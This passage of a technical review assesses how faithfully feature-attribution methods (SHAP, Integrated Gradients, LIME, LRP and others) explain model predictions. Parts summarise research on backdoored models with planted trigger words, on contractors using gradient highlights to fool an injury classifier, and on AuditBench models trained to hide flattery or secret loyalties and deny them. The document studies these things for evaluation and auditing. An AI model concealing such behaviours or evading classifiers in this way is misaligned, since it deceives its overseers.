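Each attribution produces the faster drop in the column that uses its own baseline. A researcher could therefore make either one score better by choosing how to mask. Rashid and colleagues draw their curves with the same masking function that produced their Shapley scores, which gives masking methods like theirs an advantage over gradient methods.

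The masked inputs may also look unlike anything the model saw in training. If a network stops recognising a dog when half the picture is grey, the curve can't show whether the cause is the loss of the dog's face or the grey patches themselves.

Deletion also rewards high scores for suppressors, as Clark and colleagues note, citing a proof from 2023. Replacing the truck's empty weight with the average changes the estimated load by 2 tonnes, while replacing the total weight changes it by only 1. That result is reasonable for someone studying the model's output, but not for someone looking for informative features. Finally, the curves depend only on the order of the scores, so scores of (15, 12) and (100, 1) would produce identical curves.

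### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, a test that avoids giving a model unfamiliar inputs. The analyst masks the top-ranked features throughout the training and test data, trains a new model and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on masked data, a loss of accuracy means the masking removed useful information.

However, the results then reflect the data more than the original model. Suppose a table lists each applicant's income in both dollars and euros, and the model uses only the dollar column. If the analyst removes that column, the new model will use the euro column and be just as accurate, even though the original model depended on the dollar column. A suppressor would look important in this test because no model can estimate the load exactly without the empty weight.

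In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) used ROAR to compare a new method, AGOP-IxG, with SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and LIME on two real datasets, one about income and one about credit-card defaults. AGOP-IxG is a version of gradient times input that filters the gradient with a matrix built from gradients on the training data. Katakam ranked the features by each method's average scores over the data, then replaced up to half of the features with their average values.

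The five methods almost tied. Calculated from the areas under the curves, the retrained models' average accuracy was between 78.8 and 80.1 per cent on the income data, compared with 81.5 per cent before any removal. On the credit data, it was between 74.9 and 76.7 per cent, compared with 77.4 per cent. Katakam concludes that all five methods found comparably important features. But accuracy fell by only about 1 to 3 percentage points with every method, so the test could do little to separate good rankings from bad ones. It also included no random ranking for comparison, so the tie doesn't show that the rankings were good. Because ROAR uses averaged scores, it can't check the explanation of any single prediction.

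### Randomising the weights

A check that takes less work is to replace a trained network's weights with random numbers and compute the attribution again. The network now does a different calculation, so its attribution should change. For 3a + 2b at the input (5, 1), gradient times input gives (15, 2). With random weights of −1 and 4, it gives (−5, 4). If a heatmap stays the same after the weights are randomized, it must come mostly from the picture. When Adebayo and colleagues introduced such checks in 2018, some methods' maps looked no more informative than those of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and doesn't use the network at all.

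The check can expose a bad method, but passing it doesn't show that a method is good. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would pass easily, because it would produce new scores for every network.

The result can also depend on how the analyst compares the maps. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the weights are. The digit's outline therefore remains visible after randomisation, and the two maps may look alike, especially in absolute values. The scores inside the digit could still be completely different, and comparing only those pixels would reveal this.

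### Hand-built networks

Hand-built networks allow direct comparisons with a known answer. In each of five trials, Lee and colleagues tested seven methods on 1,000 inputs for each type of model. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table gives the average squared difference between each method's scores and the correct ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Conflict, hand-built | Conflict, trained | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained | AND, hand-built | OR, hand-built |
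|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley values, sampled orders | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| LIME, no penalty | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
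| LIME with LASSO | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.058 | 0.059 |

On simple weighted sums, no method had an error above 0.006. Differences appear when features interact, and several of them result from how XAI-Units defines the correct answer.

The three gradient-based methods were perfect on the hand-built interaction models because their scores happened to match those from masking x first. Sampled Shapley values had an error of 0.073 on the hand-built networks and 0.074 on the trained ones. Because these errors are nearly equal, they probably arise because Shapley values define attribution differently, rather than from poor estimates.

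The conflict models reversed the ranking. When c cancels x in a hand-built network, the gradients are zero, so gradient-based methods give both features a score of zero. In the example where the correct answer is (6, −6), these scores are off by 6 on each feature, while the Shapley values of (3, −3) are off by 3. This makes the squared error of the gradient-based methods four times that of the Shapley values, not far from the measured ratio of 0.175 to 0.055 (about 3.2). On trained networks, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did about as well as sampled Shapley values. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the conflict over many neurons, so that fewer gradients are exactly zero.

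KernelSHAP had some of the largest errors. For any model, it estimates the same Shapley values as the method that samples feature orders, so most of the gap between their errors (0.470 and 0.055) must come from sampling error. More queries would probably have changed KernelSHAP's place in the table. Lee and colleagues instead attribute its errors to its linear surrogate, which they expect to do badly on nonlinear models.

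For AND and OR, the correct attribution divides the change in output equally among the features that would have to flip to cause it. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT matched this exactly. However, even correct attributions give AND and OR identical scores when all the features are true.

Hand-built networks are especially good at exposing software errors because their correct scores are known, unlike those of real networks. In one type, certain features add the same amount to the logit of every class, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so their correct score is zero. The version of DeepLIFT in the Captum library had an average squared error of 62.9 on these features. Lee and colleagues found that it applied a normalising step to the probabilities, although the original design intended that step for the logits. When they applied it to the logits, the error fell to zero.

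A method that passes every such test may still fail on a large network, because hand-built networks have only a few neurons with clear roles. The trained networks are more realistic but don't follow the formulas exactly, so an attribution could differ from the formula because the network does.

### Networks trained on synthetic data

Katakam also tested the five methods on networks trained on artificial tabular datasets. Each dataset had 20 features, of which only five or six affected the label. In the interaction task, the score for one of three classes was x₀x₁ + x₂, and the other two classes had similar formulas. The table below shows how well each method's ranking of the features matched the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The last column shows the share of total attribution that went to features not used in the formulas.

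| Method | Rank correlation, linear task | Rank correlation, interaction task | Score on irrelevant features, interaction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.53 | 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.47 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.43 | 53% |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.43 | 54% |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.23 | 63% |

All five methods did worse on the interaction task, and LIME fell from second place to last. However, Katakam defines the correct scores on this task as the gradient of the true formula times the input. AGOP-IxG is based on the same product, which differs from Shapley values when features interact. For x₀x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 1, 0.8), with a baseline of zero, gradient times input gives (1, 1, 0.8) and ranks x₂ last. The exact Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0.8), which rank x₂ first, so the test would count them as errors.

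The scores on irrelevant features may not all be errors either. Katakam added random noise before assigning the labels, and the networks still reached 100 per cent accuracy on their training data. They could do this only by memorising some of the noise, perhaps using the irrelevant features. An attribution that assigns some importance to those features may then be faithful to the network. Katakam left out misclassified test inputs for a similar reason, but a network can also use an irrelevant feature when it classifies an input correctly.

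Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the correct scores from the trained model. They build on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures in which software can remove a beak, a wing or another part and fill in the background behind it. The correct score for a part is the model's output with the part minus its output without the part. The training data includes birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures resemble pictures the model was trained on.

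They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then traced each outline to make a time series of distances from the bird's centre. They also trained a network on tables with three features. Their first measure, similarity, scales the two sets of scores so that each sums to 1, then adds up the smaller of the two values for each feature, so identical attributions score 1. The second measure, AUC, is how well the scores separate relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance.

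| Method | Silhouettes, similarity | Silhouettes, AUC | Time series, similarity | Tables, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 | – | 0.98 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.56 | – | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 | – | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.52 | – |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

On the silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity and the highest AUC. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP used a segmentation program to separate the bird from the background. The two methods' high AUC shows that they located the bird, but not that they identified which part of it mattered. Similarity also varied so much between pictures (standard deviations were above 0.4 for the gradient-based methods) that the small differences in the averages mean little.

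The plain gradient's 0.98 on tables is close to automatic. For tables, the correct score is the change in output when a feature falls by one step of 0.01:

f(x) − f(x with feature i lowered by 0.01) ≈ 0.01 × ∂f/∂x(i)

This is the gradient times a constant, and scaling the scores removes the constant. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT instead measured contributions relative to a baseline of zero.

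KernelSHAP's results again depend on its settings. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues gave it only 25 masked inputs for each silhouette, and on the time series it had to score up to 1,251 separate moments. They conclude that no method was consistently faithful. Their numbers support this, but those numbers reflect differences in definition and how little computation was used, as well as errors in the methods.

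Removing one part at a time also misses redundant parts, as occlusion does. If the beak and the wings are each enough to identify a bird, removing either one alone doesn't change the prediction, so the score treated as correct is zero for both.

### Planted triggers

Another way to get a known answer is to train a model to respond to an otherwise meaningless cue. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to produce a fixed token whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They then measured the share of the attribution assigned to the trigger word.

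With the model version that responded most reliably, occlusion put 100 per cent on the trigger word, sampled Shapley values 67 per cent, LIME 37 per cent, KernelSHAP 14 per cent and Integrated Gradients 4 per cent. With a less reliable version, every method was below 8 per cent, though the ranking stayed the same. Lee and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients did badly because its path runs through points halfway between two words, which don't correspond to any actual text.

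The test suits occlusion because a single word triggers the response on its own, so removing that word cancels the response. Occlusion would probably have done badly if the trigger word had appeared twice.

Occlusion also did best in an earlier test on images. In 2023, Casper and colleagues used image networks with trojans, small planted patterns that make a network give a particular answer. They compared the maps from 16 methods in the Captum library with a map that was 1 on the planted pattern and 0 elsewhere, and averaged the absolute difference over all pixels. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but only occlusion consistently beat a blank map of zeros, which the other 15 almost never did.

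A map can have a larger error than a blank one and still be useful, because this measure adds up faint scores over the whole picture. Suppose the trigger covers 100 of 10,000 pixels. The blank map is wrong by 1 on each of these, so its average error is 0.01. A map that marks the trigger perfectly but gives every other pixel a score of 0.02 has an average error of 0.0198, nearly twice as large, although a person would spot the trigger at once. But the blank map is also easy to beat, since a map that highlighted one pixel of the trigger and nothing else would have an error of 0.0099. The result shows that most of the maps spread their scores widely, but not that people would fail to find the trigger with them.

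### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP on a network that classified photographs of horses and cars. The heatmaps highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared mostly in one class. Many people took this as proof that LRP can reveal a shortcut, a clue that works in the training data but not elsewhere. Clark and colleagues asked whether attribution methods would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

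They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the data. In the linked version, a bright, translucent logo with text appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each. The third version had no logo. For each version, they trained 25 small convolutional networks, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

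The next table gives the probability that a network rated a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat.

| Training data | Tested on linked data | Tested on balanced data | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on linked data performed worse when the watermark no longer predicted the label, which shows that they had learned the shortcut. If attributions reflect what a network has learned about the label, the watermark should score much higher in these networks than in those trained on balanced data.

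Clark and colleagues explained every test picture twice, once with the watermark and once without. They measured the watermark's relative importance as

(average absolute score of the watermark's pixels) / (average absolute score of all pixels)

The five methods were Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (which averages gradients at random points between the input and a baseline), two rules for LRP, and deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation. The first three columns of the table give the average relative importance in pictures with the watermark. The next column gives the share of the variation in relative importance explained by the watermark's presence, across all three kinds of network. The last gives the share explained by whether the training data was linked or balanced.

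| Method | Linked | Balanced | No watermarks in training | Explained by presence | Explained by link to the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 67% | 3% |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 54% | 3% |

The pixels stood out in all three kinds of network when the watermark was present, but had a relative importance of about 1, the average for the picture, when it was absent. The watermark's link to the class raised the scores by an amount that was statistically clear over 1,440 test pictures but far too small to see in a single heatmap. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

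The maps also resembled those of an edge detector, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours and uses no network. Even so, the detector gave the watermark a relative importance of about 1.7. Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mainly reflect how much a structure stands out in the picture and depend only slightly on what the network learned.

A further experiment helps to explain why. It reversed the colour code, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black, and used newly trained networks, which performed just as well. The pictures looked the same and the edge detector's absolute values did not change. But Gradient SHAP and LRP's epsilon rule now gave the watermark less importance than the same area had without it, and so did Integrated Gradients in the networks trained with watermarks. Deconvolution and LRP's alpha-beta rule still gave it more. Edges therefore cannot be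 the main explanation for the methods whose results reversed. These methods multiply by the pixel's value or its distance from a baseline, which was zero here, so a bright watermark scores high when zero means black and low when zero means white.

In a second study, Clark and colleagues changed the brightness of 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles. The shortcut was much stronger here. Networks trained on the linked data scored 0.97 on similar pictures but only 0.64 when brightness was no longer a clue. Even so, every method except deconvolution gave brightness more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, whatever the network had learned.

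The study's main gap is that Clark and colleagues did not report how much the watermark changed the network's output for each picture. Their test concerns information about the label. Testing whether the scores were faithful to the network would require comparing its output with and without the watermark and checking whether larger changes went with higher scores. They had both versions of every picture, so this would have needed no new data.

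The omission matters most for the networks trained on pictures without watermarks, for which the watermark's relative importance was highest. These networks did worse on pictures with watermarks, so the watermark must have changed some of their outputs. A high score for the watermark could therefore be correct, even though it carried no information. Across all three kinds of network, the training data explained 8 to 31 per cent of the variation in relative importance, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the attributions were largely independent of the network.

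Taking absolute values may also have hidden a difference between the linked and balanced networks. If four watermark pixels score 1, −1, 1 and −1, their effects cancel, whereas scores of 1, 1, 1 and 1 add up to 4 in favour of one class. The average absolute score is 1 in both cases. The watermark could therefore have the same relative importance in a network that uses it as evidence of a dog and in one that subtracts it from the picture. Signed totals might have separated the two, although many people look at heatmaps in absolute values.

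Clark and colleagues used each method's default settings and a single network design with three convolutional layers. They chose these to stay close to ordinary practice and to the 2019 case, and they accept that other designs might give different results. For networks and settings like theirs, the study gives good reason to treat a bright watermark in an absolute-value heatmap as poor evidence that the network has linked the watermark to a class.

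### When methods disagree

Different methods often give conflicting scores for the same prediction, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Sometimes the methods measure different things. The plain gradient measures the effect of small changes to a feature, while occlusion measures the effect of removing it, so their scores can differ on the same model and both be correct. In other cases, one set of scores is a bad estimate, as with KernelSHAP and sampled Shapley values in XAI-Units, or the software has a bug, as with DeepLIFT. Two versions of one method can also conflict. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code, the watermark's importance rose under one LRP rule and fell under the other.

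Agreement between methods also doesn't prove that they are accurate. Katakam calls it circular to judge methods by how well they agree, since this rewards similarity rather than correctness. In the hand-built conflict models, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had exactly the same error, because all three rely on gradients that were zero. They would have voted unanimously for an answer that was wrong by the XAI-Units definition. The result of a vote among methods depends on how many related methods the analyst includes.

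If methods give conflicting attributions for only a few features, the analyst can query the model on every combination of those features instead of choosing between the methods. Three features take eight queries. For "superb" and "delightful" in the film review, four queries show that the words are redundant, which neither occlusion nor Shapley values reveal.

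## What can be inferred about model behaviour from an attribution?

People often use an attribution to predict what a model would do with a slightly different input. If a bank's model rejects an applicant and income has a large negative score, the applicant may conclude that earning more would help. Researchers call the search for changes that would reverse a decision "algorithmic recourse". A developer who sees a high score on a watermark may conclude that the prediction would change without it.

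Anyone who can run a model can check a conclusion about its behaviour drawn from an attribution, even without a ground truth for the scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for many kinds of model, conclusions drawn from Integrated Gradients or SHAP can be no better than random guesses.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models each have a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Between the baseline and the input, the first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the second's climbs to 2 at the midpoint and then falls to 1. Beyond the input, the first output keeps rising and the second keeps falling.

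| Value of the feature | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (input) | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the first model | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Output of the second model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 |

A complete method must give the feature a score of 1 − 0 = 1 in both models, because there is no other feature to share the difference. But increasing the feature to 1.1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which will happen.

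Bilodeau and colleagues treat this kind of inference as a test that uses the scores to give a yes or no answer to a question such as "would raising this feature raise the output?" The test's sensitivity is the probability of a yes when the true answer is yes, and its specificity is the probability of a no when the true answer is no. Each is a worst-case figure, for the model on which it is lowest.

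A test that ignores the scores and answers yes at random 70 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. These always add up to 1, however often the test answers yes. A test that looks at the scores does no better on the two models above. It sees the same score of 1 for both, so it answers yes with the same probability p. Its sensitivity is therefore at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, which gives

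sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The theorem extends this limit to models with many features and to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate scores:

scores for (αf + βg) = α × (scores for f) + β × (scores for g)

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are both linear, so if a and b are models, the scores for 3a + 2b are three times the scores for a plus twice the scores for b. If a model adds up a separate function for each feature, both methods give each feature the score that its own function would get alone. The feature in the one-feature example would therefore get the same score if its function were one term in a much larger model of this kind.

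The theorem also needs two assumptions. The first is that the class of possible models is rich enough for a model's behaviour near the input not to determine its behaviour further away, which is easily true of neural networks. The second is that the question concerns a region around the input that leaves out at least part of the baseline. Whatever the model does near the input, someone could then change its behaviour elsewhere to give the scores any desired value. In the example, the peak at 0.5 allows the second model to start at 0 and still be falling when it reaches 1.

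### Small changes and the gradient

The plain gradient distinguishes the two models. At the input, the slope is 1 for the first model and −2 for the second, so the sign correctly shows whether the output rises or falls when the feature increases slightly. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient because the gradient is not complete. It depends only on how the model behaves at the input, while Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have to account for the whole change in output between the baseline and the input.

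If the slope is not zero, its sign always matches the direction in which the output moves for small enough changes to the feature, but it can be wrong for larger ones. When the feature is 0.4, the second model's output is 1.6 and its slope is 4. Raising the feature to 0.6 increases the output to 1.8, but raising it to 0.9 lowers the output to 1.2.

An analyst can trust the slope over a smaller range when the function bends more sharply. If the slope at the input is a positive number s, and the slope never changes by more than M per unit of the feature, then increasing the feature by less than 2s/M always raises the output. With s = 1 and M = 10, this holds for increases of less than 0.2. Networks built from ReLU functions have corners where the slope jumps, so no such M exists for them.

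### Typical models

The theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that some pairs of models have the same scores and opposite behaviour, but a model trained on real data may not belong to such a pair. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the average case for a simple family of polynomials. They report that the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong for between 25 and 50 per cent of these models. Their proof assumes that the baseline averages zero, and the calculation in it gives a lower end of about 28.6 per cent.

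The figure depends on which models count as typical. For functions ax + bx², with a baseline of 0, an input of 1, and a and b drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the score is a + b and the slope at the input is a + 2b. They have opposite signs in only about 10 per cent of cases, so the score would be a fairly good guide to the effect of a small change.

Bilodeau and colleagues also compared five attribution methods on two practical tasks, training ten networks on each of eight tabular and image datasets. They conclude that running the model repeatedly can work better than many more complicated attribution methods once the task is precisely defined.

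In the one-feature example, the analyst needs only two queries, at 1 and at 1.1, to see whether the output rises. Questions about a whole region around the input take more, because the analyst has to sample many points. The longer online version of *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives a figure of about 20,000 queries for 10 features. That takes over three minutes at 10 milliseconds per query and is about 20 times what exact Shapley values need with one baseline, since 10 features have only 1,024 subsets. But the queries directly test the change that the analyst cares about, so the analyst doesn't have to infer its effect from an attribution.

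The theorem does not apply to simple model classes. In a linear model, dividing a feature's score by the difference between its value and the baseline gives its coefficient, which predicts the effect of any change to that feature. The proof covers Shapley values only when the analyst draws values for the masked features independently of the kept ones, so it excludes the version that uses the expected output given the kept features.

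The questions the theorem covers are also local. A score of 1 in the example correctly shows that the output is 1 higher than at the baseline. A complete attribution is designed to divide up this kind of difference among the features, so it suits an applicant who asks why the model scored them lower than the average customer. They would need a different method to find out what to change.

### Ruling out possible models

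In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine more generally how much an attribution narrows down what the model could be. They start with all the functions a model might compute. They first discard those that disagree with the model's prediction for the input, then those that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining functions are less complex, as a group, than those left after the first step.

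The complexity measure used here is Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a group of functions can fit random noise. To compute it, a statistician picks some data points, labels each one +1 or −1 at random and finds the function in the group that fits the labels most closely. The complexity is the average closeness of that fit over many random labellings. If a group can fit any pattern of labels, it is very complex, and we can infer almost nothing about the model's other outputs from knowing that the model belongs to it.

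By this standard, plain gradients are not informative about differentiable functions in general. Suppose an analyst learns that the output is 1 and the slope is 2 at a certain input. This rules out every function with a different slope there. But a smooth curve can pass through that point with a slope of 2 and then turn to fit any labels at the other data points, so the remaining functions are as flexible as before. Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that the gradient is right about tiny changes still holds, but without further assumptions the gradient doesn't limit the model's behaviour at any fixed distance from the input.

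Günther and colleagues proved a similar result for SHAP and decision trees. A tree of unlimited depth can have far more leaves than there are scores, so many different trees share the same scores. SHAP becomes informative if the tree is known to be shallow, and gradients become informative if the function's slopes and curvature are known to be small. An analyst therefore learns something from the explanation only if they also know that the model is fairly simple.

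Alternatively, a developer could strengthen the explanation by guaranteeing that it holds for every input within a certain distance of the one in question. If the applicant knows that the slope stays at 2 for any income within 1,000 euros of their own, they can work out the effect of earning 500 euros more. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods would be appropriate for the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act without such additional information.

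These results are about tabular data and use a demanding standard. An explanation can correctly answer one person's question and still fail the standard because it leaves a complex set of possible models. The conclusion that current explanations are "meaningless" without these guarantees goes further than the proofs, which show that the explanations don't narrow down the model's behaviour in general.

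### Rankings of correlated features

An attribution can also mislead people who generalize from the explained model to other models. Many analysts rank features by their average absolute SHAP values and treat the ranking as a fact about the problem, such as which measurements matter most for a diagnosis. But if two features are strongly correlated, retraining the same type of model with a different random seed can reverse their order.

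In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking can avoid this problem entirely. They want a ranking to be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties, not that the scores add up to the output.

The proof is four lines long, and the earlier table that lists income in both dollars and euros illustrates it. One training run produces a model that relies mostly on the dollar column, and another produces a model that relies mostly on the euro column. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, so it is unfaithful to the euro model if it ranks dollars higher and to the dollar model if it ranks euros higher. A tie would contradict neither model, but then the ranking would not be complete.

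The theorem assumes what Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. For any two features in a correlated group, there must be two models of the given type that rank them in opposite orders. They argue that this is unavoidable when the features are interchangeable in the data and training is random, with no built-in preference for either. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but an analyst still has to find out whether the assumption holds for a particular dataset. They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

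The result depends heavily on its definition of stability, which requires a ranking to be the same for every model. Someone who wants to understand one particular model doesn't need that. If the bank's model relies on the dollar column, a ranking that puts dollars first is right, even if another training run would have produced a model that relies on the euro column.

Caraker and colleagues describe a lender that must tell rejected applicants the main reason for the decision. After the lender retrains its model, the reason might change from low income to a high debt-to-income ratio. They see this as a compliance risk, and an applicant might well find it arbitrary. But each reason could still accurately describe the model that made the decision. The arbitrariness would then come from the training, and a better attribution method would not remove it.

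They compare the ranking of correlated features to a coin flip, but the 50 per cent figure applies to two features with equal effects. When the effects differ, the order may be much more stable, though their experiments give inconsistent results on how large the difference has to be. For a correlation of 0.9 and an effect difference of 0.2, one of their tables gives a reversal rate of 48 per cent and another gives 0.

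They also derive a formula for how much a boosted-tree model overuses whichever of the correlated features it happens to pick first:

overuse ratio = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.3, but they measured 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three splits deep. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction. The paper also misdescribes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. Integrated Gradients has both properties.

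DASH, a remedy for unstable rankings of correlated features, averages SHAP values over about 25 models trained with different random seeds. If the difference between two features' SHAP values is small compared with how much it varies between models, the analyst reports a tie. In tests on artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, pairs of correlated features changed order 18.7 per cent of the time with single models and 3.7 per cent with averages over 25 models. Resampling the data used to compute a single model's SHAP values made no difference, because the variation came from the training.

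Some pairs of features need more models before their order becomes stable. In a breast-cancer dataset, one pair of tumour measurements still changed order 29.8 per cent of the time with 25 models, and became stable only with 50. Training so many models can take a lot of computing, so Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five and adding more only if the order of some pair is unclear. They estimate that this would take about 12 models on average.

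DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged, but its scores describe what models of that type tend to learn from the data. For the income table, it would give dollars and euros equal scores, which is reasonable as a description of the data but wrong for a model that uses only dollars. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend showing that model's own SHAP values with a warning that their order may be unstable.

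### Attributions or test examples?

An attribution shows which parts of one input influenced the output. Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, an analyst could learn much the same by running the model on a set of test examples and noting which features go with which outputs. To find out whether a network relies on a watermark, for instance, the analyst could compare its predictions for pictures with and without one. Attributions also don't help find unusual inputs that make the model fail, because a method can explain only an input that someone already has.

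Attributions may suggest what to look for. An analyst who hasn't thought to sort the pictures by watermark might still notice a bright patch in the corner of a heatmap. However, the watermarks in Clark and colleagues' experiments stood out in the heatmaps whether or not they were linked to the class, which weakens this argument. Kang and colleagues' trolley puzzle supports it better, because the scores suggested which sentence to delete and further queries to the small Llama model confirmed that deleting it helped.

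The clearest example of people learning something new with the help of attributions is in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a language model to recognise when the next sentence of a story describes an injury to a character. They then paid contractors to write sentences that described an injury but received an injury score below 5 per cent from the classifier.

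Some contractors used an interface that highlighted the tokens with the largest gradients, so they could see which words were most likely to affect the score. Clicking a token opened a menu of plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score the most. The contractors could swap in a word, check the new score and continue from there.

The contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a successful example without these aids and 13 minutes with them. Ziegler and colleagues then retrained the classifier on the examples people had found, which made it harder to fool. Against the new classifier, they took an average of 44 minutes without the aids and 26 minutes with them. Contractors also said the work was much more frustrating without the aids.

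These successes would have been hard to match by browsing test examples. At the strict cut-off that Ziegler and colleagues chose for actual use, the original classifier missed only 2 of 2,447 injuries in ordinary test data. The contractors faced a looser cut-off, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but so few failures would have given an analyst little to study. The highlights helped people create new inputs from the ones they had.

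However, the experiment tested the highlights and the menu of replacements together. The menu may account for most or all of the improvement, since it showed writers directly which changes would lower the score. The highlights used the plain gradient, which is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a word is not one. Writers didn't have to trust the gradient, though, because they could check the score after every edit. The method also took a lot of human effort and searched only near a starting example.

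More recent work on auditing has mostly used tools other than input attribution. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a particular country, and to avoid admitting them. An AI agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right. The researchers tested 13 sets of tools, including several that read or change the model's activations, but none that used input attributions.

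The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied text openings, had the audited model continue them and showed the agent all the results. Tools that used the model's internals helped with some models but did less well overall, and sparse autoencoders, which identify learned features, provided little benefit.

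A tool that only collects more examples of behaviour succeeded, which fits the practical objection, although attributions might have done better or worse than the tools in the comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which revealed useful evidence did not always help the agent, because it sometimes underused them or failed to turn the evidence into a correct guess. An auditor using an attribution method would also have to find a prompt that brings out a secret loyalty before there was an output to explain, and the loyalty may affect only a few kinds of conversation.

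## Do clear heatmaps help people understand a model?

An attribution can be correct and still be useless to the person looking at it. Researchers run user studies to test whether heatmaps help people, but they define "help" in several ways, and a heatmap that does well by one definition may fail by another.

### What the studies measure

The easiest way to test whether a heatmap helps people is to have them rate how well it explains the prediction, or how much they trust the model. Other studies ask participants to predict the model's output for new inputs, a task called forward simulation. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, argue that people who understand a model's rules should be able to use them to predict what it will do. Some studies show participants the model's answer and ask whether it is right. Others measure whether people are better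 at a task, such as identifying birds, when they have the model's help.

These measures can conflict. For the network that recognises horses by a photographer's watermark, a heatmap that highlights the horse would probably get good ratings, but it would lead people to expect that the network also recognises horses in pictures without a watermark. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls it confirmation bias when people conclude that a network uses an object because the heatmap highlights it, although the network may rely on something else. A heatmap that highlights the watermark might look wrong and still let people predict the network's mistakes. Neither map would help people decide whether the picture shows a horse, because they can already see that.

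### Ratings of sufficiency and trust

People give clearer maps better ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. The maps came from three versions of a network. The first had ordinary training, the second had adversarial training, which uses images that an algorithm has altered to cause mistakes, and the third combined adversarial training with a filter that blurs the activation maps in an early layer.

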